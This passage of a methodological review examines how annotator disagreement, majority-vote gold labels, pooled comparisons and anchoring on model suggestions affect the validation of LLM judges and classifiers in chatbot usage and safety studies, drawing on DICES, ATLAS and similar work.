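On MultiPref, this method predicted annotators' choices as well as the standard model did (66.4% against 66.3%) and was better at detecting sharply divided pairs. Given one such pair and one on which annotators agreed, it identified the divided pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the standard model and 50% for guessing. On HelpSteer2, the best method of this kind predicted the full spread of scores from 1 to 5 and reached 64.8%. This is a real gain, but the detector is still so weak that a developer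 who used it to remove divisive pairs from the training data would also remove many that people agreed on and miss many divisive ones.

### Differences between groups and within them

If some disagreement comes from experience, annotators with similar backgrounds might label alike. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a large set of labelled chatbot conversations for testing this. Its more balanced part has 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers recruited 123 annotators in the United States across three age groups and several racial and ethnic groups, then removed 19 for poor work, such as labelling suspiciously fast. Each of the other 104 labelled every conversation by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. If an annotator answered "yes" to any question, the conversation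 counted as unsafe for that annotator. A second part has 990 conversations, each labelled by 60 to 70 annotators from India and the United States.

Each conversation has enough labels to measure agreement within each group, but the ranking of the groups depends on the measure. Latino annotators agreed most by a chance-corrected coefficient, while White annotators agreed most by the share who chose a conversation's most popular label. A group that calls nearly everything safe can score high on the second measure and low on the first, an effect known as the kappa paradox, so neither result alone shows that a group shares a view of safety.

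Later studies have applied the same approach to AI-generated images. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated pools of annotators from particular groups and looked for images that one pool would flag and everyone else would pass. White annotators missed 17 cases of bias that the others flagged, and Generation Z annotators caught more bias than older ones. Age made little difference for violent or explicit images. Some images would also divide randomly chosen groups in this way, so these counts mean most when they are well above the number found with random groups.

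*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses a more direct method, comparing how well members of a group agree with one another and how well they agree with outsiders. If the members agree no better with one another than with outsiders, group membership predicts little about how someone labels.

A real difference between groups can be almost no help in predicting how an individual will label a conversation. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men call a certain conversation unsafe. Two women chosen at random agree on it 50.5% of the time, and a woman and a man agree 49.5% of the time. With equal numbers of women and men, gender accounts for 1% of the variation in the labels. But the majority label changes from "unsafe" to "safe" if the annotators are all men instead of all women. The make-up of the pool can therefore determine the label in a close case, even though most of the disagreement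 is within each group.

Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring a person's labels from a group average, an error called the ecological fallacy. They also report that group effects depend on the task. Political and racial attitudes are related to how people judge toxic language, including how they judge African American English, but demographic attributes don't consistently explain disagreement about the sentiment of a text or the similarity of two words. For offensiveness, one study found that moral values mattered more than geography or culture. If so, a project that balances its annotators by age and race may still have an unbalanced mix of moral values.

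### Disagreement among experts

Mental health experts often agree when they judge chatbot replies, but their knowledge and care don't eliminate disagreement. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional reliance on the chatbot. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

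OpenAI does not report how often the clinicians approved of a reply, so we can't tell how good their agreement of 71% to 77% is. If they approved of half the replies, kappa is 0.42 to 0.54. If they approved of 80%, it is only 0.09 to 0.28.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models on eight scales from 1 to 5, including empathy, correctness and potential harm. The psychiatrists had detailed descriptions of every score and a 90-minute training session. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor reliability. The ratings were furthest apart for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and closest for those about attention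 deficit disorder, though the difference was only about 0.14 of a point.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot acknowledged its limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Expert A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

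Jafari and colleagues argue that the three experts have different clinical philosophies. Expert A puts avoiding harm first, B wants to keep the person engaged and seeking help, and C stresses cultural context. On this view, further discussion would produce only a false consensus, because one of them would have to give up a defensible position. The interviews support this for boundaries, where the experts' standards do conflict.

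The same dispute also looks like ambiguity in the task. One extra sentence in the rubric, saying whether an explicit reminder is necessary, would probably have removed most of it. C could follow that rule and still think it was wrong. The evidence for three consistent philosophies is also weaker outside boundaries. The study has only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so it can't separate a philosophy from a personal scoring habit. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so we don't know how consistent each psychiatrist was. The paper also first defines 5 as the best score on every scale, but later interprets C's high scores on the two harm scales as greater concern. By the first definition, those scores mean that C found the replies less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did.

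*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used narrower questions. Clinicians helped write 22 safety criteria for chatbots that talk to teenagers, and refined them over 11 rounds of review. Three clinicians then independently decided whether each criterion applied to each of 30 simulated conversations and, if so, whether the chatbot had met, partly met or missed it. At least two of the three agreed in 612 of 658 cases, or 93%.

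This figure is less impressive than it looks, because most criteria didn't apply to most conversations. If the clinicians had chosen "does not apply" at random 80% of the time and divided the rest evenly, at least two would still have agreed in 93% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55, so they did far better than chance but still disagreed a good deal. They disagreed mostly about whether a criterion applied. For example, one criterion covers indirect signs of suicide risk when a teenager hasn't mentioned suicide. Deciding whether a remark is such a sign takes clinical judgement, and a detailed description of the right response doesn't help with that decision.

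*When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a dataset in which practising lawyers assigned real requests for help to areas of law. Equally qualified lawyers sometimes chose different areas for the same request, depending on their speciality. Such a request may well belong to both areas.

### Whether the majority label is the truth

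Most projects settle disagreements by taking the majority label as the gold label. The case for treating it as true, and not just convenient, rests on four premises:

1. Each item has one correct label.
2. Each annotator is more likely than not to choose it.
3. Annotators make their mistakes independently.
4. The annotators are the right people to ask.

If the first three hold for a yes-or-no label, the majority is more likely to be right than a single annotator. Three annotators who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time, and adding more annotators brings the figure closer to 100%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century.

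The first premise fails for matters of taste. No fact determines whether 53 words or 356 is the right length for advice about a necklace. The majority label can still show what most annotators prefer, as a survey would, but the annotators in the minority haven't made a mistake.

The second premise fails when a question needs knowledge that most annotators lack. If each annotator has only a 40% chance of spotting that the azithromycin reply is misleading, a majority of three will spot it 35% of the time and a majority of 11 only 25%, so adding annotators makes the label worse. Xu and Jurgens note the same danger in complex tasks, where experts may be outnumbered.

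Shared beliefs undermine the third premise. If all the annotators believe that antibiotics cure sore throats, their votes carry little more information than one vote. Annotators can also all misunderstand the same dialect or miss the same slur.

When 10% of annotators belong to the group that an insult targets, they can never outvote the rest, however well they understand it. One chapter of Fleisig's *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicts both which group a text targets and how individual annotators would rate it, so researchers can examine the targeted group's ratings separately. Another chapter treats preference labelling as an election and the method of combining labels as a voting rule that someone has chosen.

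Defenders of majority vote can concede that it doesn't establish the truth and still make a strong argument that somebody has to decide. A chatbot sends one reply, a moderation system either blocks a message or lets it through, and an engineer can't implement a policy of "40% unsafe". Averaging and majority vote also take little effort, give predictable results and are hard for one eccentric annotator to distort. Jafari and colleagues object that an average of the psychiatrists' ratings reflects no individual expert's judgement, but that alone is not a reason to reject averaging, because an average can be a good estimate of a profession's opinion without matching any member's.

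However, rules other than majority vote can also produce a decision. Suppose that letting a harmful reply through is three times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Suppose also that the share of annotators who call a reply harmful is a fair estimate of the probability that it is. Then blocking does less expected damage whenever that share is above 25%, but majority rule would let through a reply that 40% of annotators called harmful. Majority rule gives the two mistakes equal weight, which is a policy choice even if nobody made it deliberately.

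Some decisions can also vary between users, such as how long a chatbot's answers should be, but its rule on suicide can't sensibly depend on each user's taste. The practical course is to keep every annotator's label and apply the decision rule afterwards, so that others can see what result a different rule would have given. This need not make training much harder. MBZUAI describes a study that compared 14 training methods on six datasets. Training directly on individual labels, or on the share of annotators who chose each label, usually worked better than more elaborate methods.

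### Whose judgement should count

When annotators disagree about what a user felt or wanted, it seems natural to ask the user. Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Authors Should Annotate*, using a commercial chatbot called echo. After certain messages, the chatbot asked users short questions about their feelings or motives, with four options written by an LLM. Users earned eight cents per answer. The researchers then gave 1,962 of these questions, with the conversations, to crowdworkers and three language models. Thirty volunteers, whom the paper calls experts, answered 300 of the questions.

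Crowdworkers chose the user's own answer 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The volunteers and the language models did so about 42% to 43% of the time. When all three volunteers who saw a question agreed, they matched the user 63% of the time, but they all agreed on only 46 of the 300 questions.

Ma and colleagues conclude that users give better labels than third parties, but part of the gap comes from the questions they asked. When one user typed "How to make a blanket?", annotators had to choose whether the motive was relaxation, a gift, personal use or curiosity. They couldn't do much better than guess, because the message contains no information about the motive. Other options overlapped, such as "Frustrated" and "A bit annoyed". Some users may also have clicked quickly for the eight cents, and the researchers didn't check for this by asking them the same question twice.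 As further evidence, the researchers showed that a language model could predict a user's answers better from the same user's other answers than from third parties' labels. This is unsurprising, since the answers being predicted were also the user's own. Three of the six researchers work for the company behind echo, which offers this kind of labelling as a service.

The result still matters for usage statistics. A label such as "wanted emotional support" is meant to describe the user's state of mind, and third parties may judge that poorly even when they agree with one another. Asking a sample of users what they wanted would show how poorly. Users have no special authority on other questions, though. The user in Delhi knows whether the reply was reassuring but not whether it was medically correct, and Ma and colleagues accept that someone other than the author must judge whether a text is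 hate speech.

Members of the affected group are best placed to label hurtful language, because they know how such words are used against them. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. But members of a group also disagree with each other, so a project needs several of them and a rule for combining their labels. Clinicians are best placed to judge whether advice is medically sound. They have less authority on how cautious a chatbot should be, where Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and peer supporters may have different and equally relevant views.

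The people who write a policy have the final say on what it requires. In DICES, a safety specialist from the team that writes the labelling guidelines labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five colleagues checked the labels. These labels conflicted with the majority of the 104 annotators on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of conversations, only the specialists chose "unsafe", and in 4% only the majority did. The specialists' labels are the right ones for counting policy violations, but they would overestimate the share of conversations the public considers unsafe by 26 percentage points.

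## Checking automatic labels when humans disagree

Once a project has decided whose judgement counts, it usually checks an LLM classifier or LLM judge against its gold labels. If the model matches them often enough, it labels the rest of the log on its own.

This check assumes that each item has one correct label and that the gold label usually matches it. If annotators split three to two over whether a user sounds distressed, the model's label counts as correct only if it matches the majority's. A label may count as wrong even if some of the majority would also have accepted it.

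### When more than one label is reasonable

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, describe how an annotator gets from an opinion to a label:

1. The annotator reads the item and finds one or more labels reasonable. For the question "Is this reply toxic?", this response set can be {yes}, {no} or {yes, no}.
2. Under forced choice, an annotator whose set is {yes, no} has to pick one. Some people lean towards "yes" in such cases and others towards "no".
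3. The annotator may also make a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button.
4. The researchers combine everyone's labels, for example by majority vote.

Leaving mistakes aside, the second step can be written as a formula:

share choosing "yes" = share with {yes} + *t* × share with {yes, no}

Here *t* is how often annotators who would accept either label choose "yes". Suppose 20% of annotators find only "yes" reasonable, 50% find only "no" reasonable, and 30% would accept both and split evenly (*t* = 0.5). Then 35% choose "yes", although 50% find it reasonable.

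An analyst who sees only the 35% can't tell how many annotators consider each label reasonable. The figure would be the same if 5% accepted only "yes", 35% accepted only "no" and 60% accepted both, in which case 65% consider "yes" reasonable. It would also be the same if 35% were sure the reply was toxic and the rest were sure it wasn't. Mistakes add another unknown. If annotators click the wrong button 5% of the time, the 35% in the first example becomes 36.5%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the question has a separate answer for every possible set, including one, such as "maybe", that annotators must use whenever both labels are reasonable.

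Here is an invented example of the harm this can do. People and two models label 100 messages by whether the user sounds distressed. For 30 messages, such as "I've been dreading work lately", everyone finds both labels reasonable, but people choose "not distressed" when they have to pick one, while Model A labels them "distressed". Model B also labels these messages "not distressed", but it misses half of the clearly distressed users.

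| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clearly distressed | Distressed | Distressed | Distressed for 10, not for 10 |
| 50 clearly not distressed | Not | Not | Not |
| 30 where both labels are reasonable | Not | Distressed | Not |
| **Forced choices that match people's** | | 70% (kappa 0.40) | 90% (kappa 0.62) |
| **Response sets that match people's** | | 100% | 90% |

The usual check selects Model B, although Model A matches people's judgements on every message. A company that wants to offer a helpline number whenever "distressed" is a reasonable label should offer it for 50 messages. Model A finds all 50 when asked for all reasonable labels, and Model B finds 40. If the company wants only the clear cases, Model A finds all 20 and Model B finds 10.

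Forced choice still makes sense if the company will later ask the model the same forced-choice question and wants ties broken as its annotators break them. On that question, Model A would label 50 messages distressed and Model B 10, compared with the annotators' 20. But a developer who validates a judge often doesn't know what others will use it for. A moderation team may want to block every doubtful reply, while a researcher may want to count only the flagrant ones. Guerdan and colleagues therefore prefer response sets, which let whoever uses the judge decide how to treat doubtful cases.

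### The toxicity experiment

Guerdan and colleagues compared eight LLMs on 11 tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent, to see how often the usual check picks the wrong LLM as judge. Each LLM answered repeatedly, both by choosing a single label and by listing every reasonable one. They then asked which LLM would make the same decisions as people about what to block, and which would most accurately estimate how common a property is.

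On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight LLMs by forced-choice agreement, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small ranked first when the models were measured against response sets, and Claude's decisions to block or allow were 30% less consistent with people's. In the final version of the paper, which Guerdan and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference, the largest loss from the usual check is 31% across nine LLMs. Both percentages are probably percentage points, because the earlier version also gives an extra error of 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1, as 28%.

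The human response sets in this experiment are simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed that a share of the annotators who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this share over the range they had measured in the LLMs, which was 10% to 53% for fluency, and kept it the same for every item in a task. Real annotators surely have more doubts about some items than others. The experiment therefore shows that Mistral Small could rank above Claude, but the 30% isn't a measurement of what people think about toxic comments.

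The researchers also ran the fluency comparison as if people had no doubts about their labels, so its result does not depend on imagined doubts. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people's forced choices best by one common measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate. This mismatch arose because the LLMs' forced choices were a poor guide to which labels they rated as reasonable. The mismatch would matter less to someone who only asks the model for a single label.

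The remedies take fairly little extra work. Researchers can add a well-defined "maybe" option, or ask annotators for every label they consider reasonable (a response set). If they already have forced choices, they can collect both forced choices and response sets on a small sample. In the simulations, 100 such items were almost as useful as response sets for the whole dataset. With forced choices alone, comparing the full split of labels usually worked better than comparing majority labels. Nobody has yet shown how consistently people give response sets, and an annotator who interprets "reasonable" loosely will list both labels for nearly every item.

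### Why a pooled label favours the model

Researchers often report that a model agrees with humans better than humans agree with each other. They usually compare the model's agreement with a majority or median label to the average agreement between two individuals. This favours the model, because combining several people's labels removes some of their mistakes.

Suppose the three annotators from the jury theorem are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. Any two of them agree on 68% of items. A model that is also right 80% of the time, and makes its own independent mistakes, agrees with the majority on 74%. It appears to beat people by six points, although it is exactly as accurate as each of them. The model should instead be compared with a fourth such annotator, who would also agree with the majority on 74% of items.

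*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to three datasets from software engineering. The first has 1,163 summaries of computer code, with three annotators for each. The second has 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to changes in a program. Six people rated how well each note described what had changed and why. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. For each dataset, the researchers used the LLM judge that had done best in the original study.

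They then compared each annotator's ratings with the median of the others' ratings. The table shows some of the results as Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for close ratings.

| Rating | Average agreement among people | One person against the others' median | LLM judge against everyone's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of summaries (Java code) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Adequacy of summaries (Python code) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
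| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the last two rows, the judge does worse than a single person given the same kind of test, although it seems to beat people if its score is compared with the first column. The readability difference is too uncertain to count as a real shortfall. The held-out person is also compared with a slightly noisier median, because it comes from one fewer annotator than the judge's.

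### Items that people dispute

Comparing a model with a pooled label can make the model seem better than people on the items they disagree about most. In a study by He and colleagues, on the half of the commit messages with the least consensus about "why", GPT-4's agreement with the median human label was 0.63, while people's average agreement with one another was 0.40. A held-out person's agreement with the median was 0.57, so most of GPT-4's lead came from the pooled label, and the remaining 0.06 was not statistically significant.

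Holding out a person did not make the comparison fair for the most disputed code summaries, which all three annotators had scored differently for adequacy. On these, GPT-4-turbo reached 0.41 to 0.45 and a held-out person about zero. The gap arises partly from how researchers select disputed items. Suppose three people rate a summary 1, 3 and 5. The person who gave 1 is compared with a median of 4 from the other two, and the person who gave 5 with a median of 2, so each is three points off. A judge that gives 4 is compared with a median of 3 and is one point off. Researchers selected the summary because the people disagreed, and the judge's rating played no part in the selection.

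Two controls measure the size of this effect:

- For the summaries, a person took the judge's place. The other two annotators' ratings determined which summaries counted as disputed and also set the standard. This human "judge" beat the human baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30.
- For the commit messages, three of the six annotators determined which messages were disputed, and the other three supplied the ratings for the comparison. Averaged over all 20 ways of dividing the six, GPT-4's lead on "why" shrank to 0.03.

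The first control is particularly convincing because the same reasoning would make every annotator superhuman. But GPT-4 still had a small, significant advantage on disputed "why" messages when the researchers compared its ratings with those of individual people, without pooling. It would therefore also be too strong to claim that models never match a panel better than its members do.

He and colleagues also tested two systems that combine several LLM agents, along with three newer models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. None of the five beat the original judge on more than four of nine comparisons. Opus matched people better than GPT-4 did on what had changed (0.54 against 0.41) but worse on why it had changed (0.60 against 0.75). On the conciseness of Java summaries, GPT-5.5 scored −0.01, while the much older GPT-4-turbo scored 0.45.

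Agreement with a panel measures how closely a judge's ratings resemble the panel's, so these results don't show that GPT-5.5 understands code less well. The researchers reused prompts from the original studies, and the new models may apply the rating scale or the word "concise" differently. They may also detect faults that the annotators overlooked, which would lower their scores. Readability was an exception, with an agent system called CodeVisionary reaching 0.52 and a held-out person 0.40. That lead was statistically significant in a stricter version of the comparison, but the nine students agreed so little with one another that resembling them is a modest achievement.

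He and colleagues also propose a score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which 0 means random rating and 1 means the judge is as close to individual annotators as they are to one another. The score gives more weight to items on which people agree more closely, relative to random ratings. If all scores are equally common overall, ratings of 5, 5 and 5 get a weight of 2, ratings of 4, 4 and 3 get 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get 0. This is a sensible way to rank judges, but it suits a study of distress or pushback less well because the disputed conversations are often the ones the study is about.

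The effects of pooling and selection are arithmetic, so they also apply to chatbot conversations, though the gaps may differ in size. Most usage labels are categories rather than ratings, and some, such as "programming", are much easier to assign than "concise". Annotators can also examine code directly, but they have to infer what a user wanted from the conversation. Holding out one annotator works properly only when there are at least four, and few usage studies have that many.

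### Validation in company usage studies

In their study of ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations. According to a review on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, the human annotators reached a kappa of 0.46 for topic and only 0.13 for the quality of the interaction. Agreement on topic was low enough that small differences between topics warrant caution. On quality, the annotators barely agreed beyond chance, so comparing the classifier with their majority label can't establish much about either the classifier or the label.

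Google checked its labels in more detail. For *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) sorted about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products by occupation and by everyday activity. Gemini models summarised the conversations, software grouped similar summaries, and Gemini labelled each group. Three in-house annotators then used the same kind of summary to label about 120 groups by occupation and about 120 by everyday activity. They also labelled 110 WildChat conversations as work or not work.

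The report compares Gemini's labels with the label that at least two of the three people chose. It also gives the average kappa over all pairs of annotators, with and without Gemini as a fourth annotator. Three people form three pairs, and adding Gemini creates three more, so readers can use the two averages to calculate Gemini's average kappa with individual people.

| Label | Kappa between two people | Gemini and the majority | Gemini and one person (calculated) |
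|---|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 0.48 | 0.71 | about 0.57 |
| Activity, 17 broad groups | 0.74 | 0.77 | about 0.73 |
| Activity, second level | 0.58 | 0.78 | about 0.58 |
| Occupation, 23 major groups | 0.66 | 0.83 | about 0.69 |
| Occupation, minor groups | 0.55 | 0.81 | about 0.61 |

Gemini agrees with a person about as well as another person does, and somewhat better for minor occupational groups and for work. It appears far better than people at sorting conversations by occupation in a comparison of the first two columns, but most of that lead disappears in the last column. The obvious explanation for its advantage on work is that its instructions said that job hunting and studying do not count as work, while the annotators had less detailed definitions.

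Comparing with the majority label also leaves out the hardest cases, because there is no majority when three people choose three different labels. If Gemini is counted as wrong in all those cases, its kappa for second-level activities falls from 0.78 to 0.62.

Iscenko and colleagues write that their classifiers perform "at least at the human-expert levels" in these exercises. The figures support only the narrower claim that Gemini labels short summaries about as consistently as three in-house annotators do. The annotators read summaries that Gemini had written, so they could not notice what the summaries left out or got wrong.

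In a second test, which covered the whole process, Gemini wrote conversations to fit known occupations and activities, and the researchers checked whether the system recovered them. It found the right major occupational group 72% of the time, the exact occupation 42% and the exact task 23%. Some of these errors may be fair readings of an ambiguous conversation, and text written by Gemini may be unusually easy for it to classify. The results still support the advice of Iscenko and colleagues to trust the broad groups more than the detailed ones.

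Anthropic took another approach in a study of nearly 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025. In two pilots on WildChat, its researchers revised their definitions and prompts until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. But 80% agreement is easy to reach if one label is very common. Revising until agreement is high enough also usually overstates it a little, unless researchers confirm the result on a fresh sample.

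### Whether unreliable labels set a ceiling

On some measurements, though not all, low human agreement means that no model can do better, because a labeller can't exceed the reliability of its scheme.

In the earlier example, where each annotator is right 80% of the time, the kappa between two annotators is 0.36. A perfect model would agree with each annotator on 80% of items, for a kappa of 0.60, and with the majority of three on 90%, for a kappa of 0.79. So a model that is more accurate than every annotator can agree with them better than they agree with one another. In this simple case, the highest kappa a model can reach with one annotator is the square root of the kappa between two annotators (√0.36 = 0.60).

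Unreliable labels limit what a check can reveal. A researcher who measured a kappa of 0.60 between a perfect model and one annotator might reject the model as mediocre. An imperfect model that shared the annotators' mistakes could score higher. To tell the two models apart, the researcher needs better evidence than the annotators' labels, such as a specialist's diagnosis or the user's own account of what they wanted.

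The argument also holds only if a correct label exists. If people disagree because "distressed" has no sharp edge, a model that consistently applies one cut-off is no more accurate than people who apply another. Models aren't always consistent either. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that LLM judges give different ratings to the same text when they are run again. Researchers should measure this too, because a model that labels a quarter of the items differently on a second run can't agree closely with anyone.

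### The alternative annotator test

Some researchers use a formal test to decide whether a model can replace people. Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025, and Chua and colleagues used it to choose the LLMs that labelled RabakBench. It works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, compare how closely the model and that annotator match the remaining annotators.
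3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. The proposed allowance is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

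The test has an advantage over the usual check because it holds the model and the person to the same standard, but its result depends heavily on the allowance. Suppose that over 100 items the model and an expert tie on 70, the model is closer on 10 and the expert is closer on 20. The model does at least as well as the expert on 80% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 90%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model wins this comparison at the usual 5% level, before any correction for testing several annotators, even though the expert was closer twice as often. With an allowance of 0.1, the model doesn't win. In a sample of 50 with the same proportions, it doesn't win even at 0.2, because the result is too uncertain.

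The allowance is a defensible business decision, since a slightly worse annotator that costs almost nothing can be a bargain. But passing the test then means that the model is good enough for the price, and readers may think it means the model is as good as an expert. Careless annotators also make the test easier to pass, because each person the model has to beat matches the others poorly. And since the test averages over all items, a model can pass while missing most examples of a rare category such as self-harm. If the annotators had to choose a single label, the result also depends on how they broke ties.

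### When annotators see the model's label first

All these comparisons require human labels that don't depend on the model's. People tend to accept a label they are shown, so having annotators correct the model's labels saves time but makes their own labels less independent.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 labels. Some annotators saw an LLM's suggestions for subjective labels and others didn't. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster. Annotators adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the gold standard for evaluating LLMs, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

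Suppose annotators working alone agree with a model on 70% of items. If seeing the model's suggested label persuades them in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, measured agreement rises to 85%, even though the model has not improved. Two annotators who see the same suggestions will also agree more with each other, so a high kappa between them does not rule out this effect.

ATLAS may contain an example. When the three annotators chose labels themselves, their majority label matched Gemini's major occupational group for 85% of the clusters. When they saw Gemini's labels for a new sample and judged whether each was reasonable, they approved 96%. For broad activity groups, the figures were 83% and 98%.

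Iscenko and colleagues attribute the gap to overlapping categories, since someone who chooses "management" can still accept "business and finance". That is plausible, and it is the same idea as a response set with two labels. But the question also let annotators approve a label that was "close enough", and seeing the label may have influenced them. To separate these explanations, the researchers could show some annotators another person's label, or one from a neighbouring category, without revealing where it came from. If people approved the neighbouring label nearly as often as Gemini's, the 96% would be weak evidence for Gemini's accuracy.

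Reviewing a model's labels is still a good way to find blunders, and Bush and colleagues corrected their language labels this way. For a gold standard, annotators should label the sample before they see any suggestions, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did. If there is time for only one round of annotation, a few hundred labels assigned without suggestions are more useful for validation than thousands of approved suggestions.

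## What labelling problems do to claims about use and quality

An analyst can still get a good estimate from a classifier that makes many mistakes if they know how many it makes and of which kind. If uncorrected, these mistakes can inflate a usage share, shrink the measured gap between two chatbots, or create an apparent gap between two groups of users whom a chatbot served equally well.

### Correcting a share

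A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of conversations outside a category that it puts there by mistake. Together with recall and the true share, it determines the percentage that ends up in a report:

observed share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

An analyst who knows the precision can instead rearrange the formula that links prevalence, precision and recall:

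true share = observed share × precision / recall

Correcting for labelling errors can cut a category's share by more than half. In the donated ChatGPT histories, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the "Expressing" label had grown to about a fifth of conversations by early 2026, when their data ends. With their precision of 0.35 and recall of 0.78, an observed 20% corresponds to a true share of 0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78, or about 9%.

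This estimate is rough because it depends on very few conversations. Precision divided by recall equals the number of conversations the researcher labelled Expressing divided by the number the classifier labelled Expressing. The smallest counts that fit the two published rates are 9 for the researcher and 20 for the classifier, including 7 that both labelled Expressing. With these counts, the 95% interval for the corrected share is about 5% to 16%. Doubling all the counts would also fit the published rates, and would narrow the interval to about 6% to 13%.

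The 9% also assumes that the precision of 0.35 applies to the final months. Precision usually rises as a category becomes more common, so an analyst might prefer to assume that the false-positive rate stayed the same. The two published rates leave that rate open:

| Expressing labels among the 194 checked conversations | False-positive rate | True share behind an observed 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20, of which 7 correct | 13 of 185, or 7% | 18% |
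| 40, of which 14 correct | 26 of 176, or 15% | 8% |

With the smaller counts, the corrected figure is hardly lower than the observed one. The full counts and the date of each checked conversation would resolve most of this uncertainty.

### Whether people confide in ChatGPT more than before

If the true share at the end was 9%, the classifier had wrongly labelled 13% of all conversations Expressing. Since 91% of conversations belonged elsewhere, its false-positive rate was 13/91, or about 14%. That rate can't have applied from the start, because the classifier would then have labelled about 14% of conversations Expressing even if none belonged there. The observed share in the early years was only a few percent.

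Even the lower estimate of 7% is too high for those years, so the classifier's error rates probably changed over time. However, that estimate is based on 13 errors, and the true rate could easily be 4%. If the error rates did change, one possible reason is that the conversations changed. If users gave more background before asking for something, the classifier would have had more messages to mistake for pure expression, and the majority vote across a conversation would have been Expressing more often.

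How much of the growth is real depends on how much the false-positive rate rose. The table uses an invented starting share of 3%, invented false-positive rates and a constant recall of 0.78.

| False-positive rate | True share at the start | True share at the end | Precision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 1% | 24% | 92% |
| Rises from 2% to 14% | 1% | 9% | 37% |
| Rises from 2% to 19% | 1% | 2% | 7% |

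The middle row is closest to the measured precision of 35%. If that row is right, expressive conversations became much more common, but their share rose by about 8 percentage points instead of the observed 17.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have stronger evidence that the growth did not come from new users. They compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, a median of 20 months apart. The Expressing share rose by an average of 13.7 points (95% interval 12.0 to 15.3), and it rose for 81% of the users. But the interval accounts only for uncertainty from the sampling of users and treats every label as correct. A rising rate of false positives for Expressing would also look like growth within users, and it would lower the shares of Asking and Doing, which fell by 10.6 and 3.0 points.

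Brazil had the largest rise (16.2 points) and also the best agreement between the classifier and the researcher on intent. This suggests that the growth isn't concentrated where the labels are worst, but the evidence is weak because the researcher checked only about 50 conversations per country.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that the change may have happened because users learned that giving context produces better answers, or because newer models lead people to share more. They say their data can't separate the two. One of their results seems to favour the second explanation. Users who began in 2022–23 and users who began in 2024 had similar Expressing shares at the same dates, only 2.7 points apart on average. If each person had gradually learned to confide, the earlier group should have been well ahead. The result fits better with a change that reached everyone at once, whether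 in the chatbot, in what people had heard about it, or in the classifier's errors.

The share of conversations with some personal disclosure has very likely grown, since many of those the classifier wrongly labelled Expressing probably contained a disclosure along with a request. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which used a different collection of ChatGPT histories, also found that users disclosed more kinds of personal data, did so more often, and more often treated the chatbot as a companion. The evidence doesn't support the claim that a fifth of conversations consist of people confiding instead of asking.

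### Comparing chatbots and groups of users

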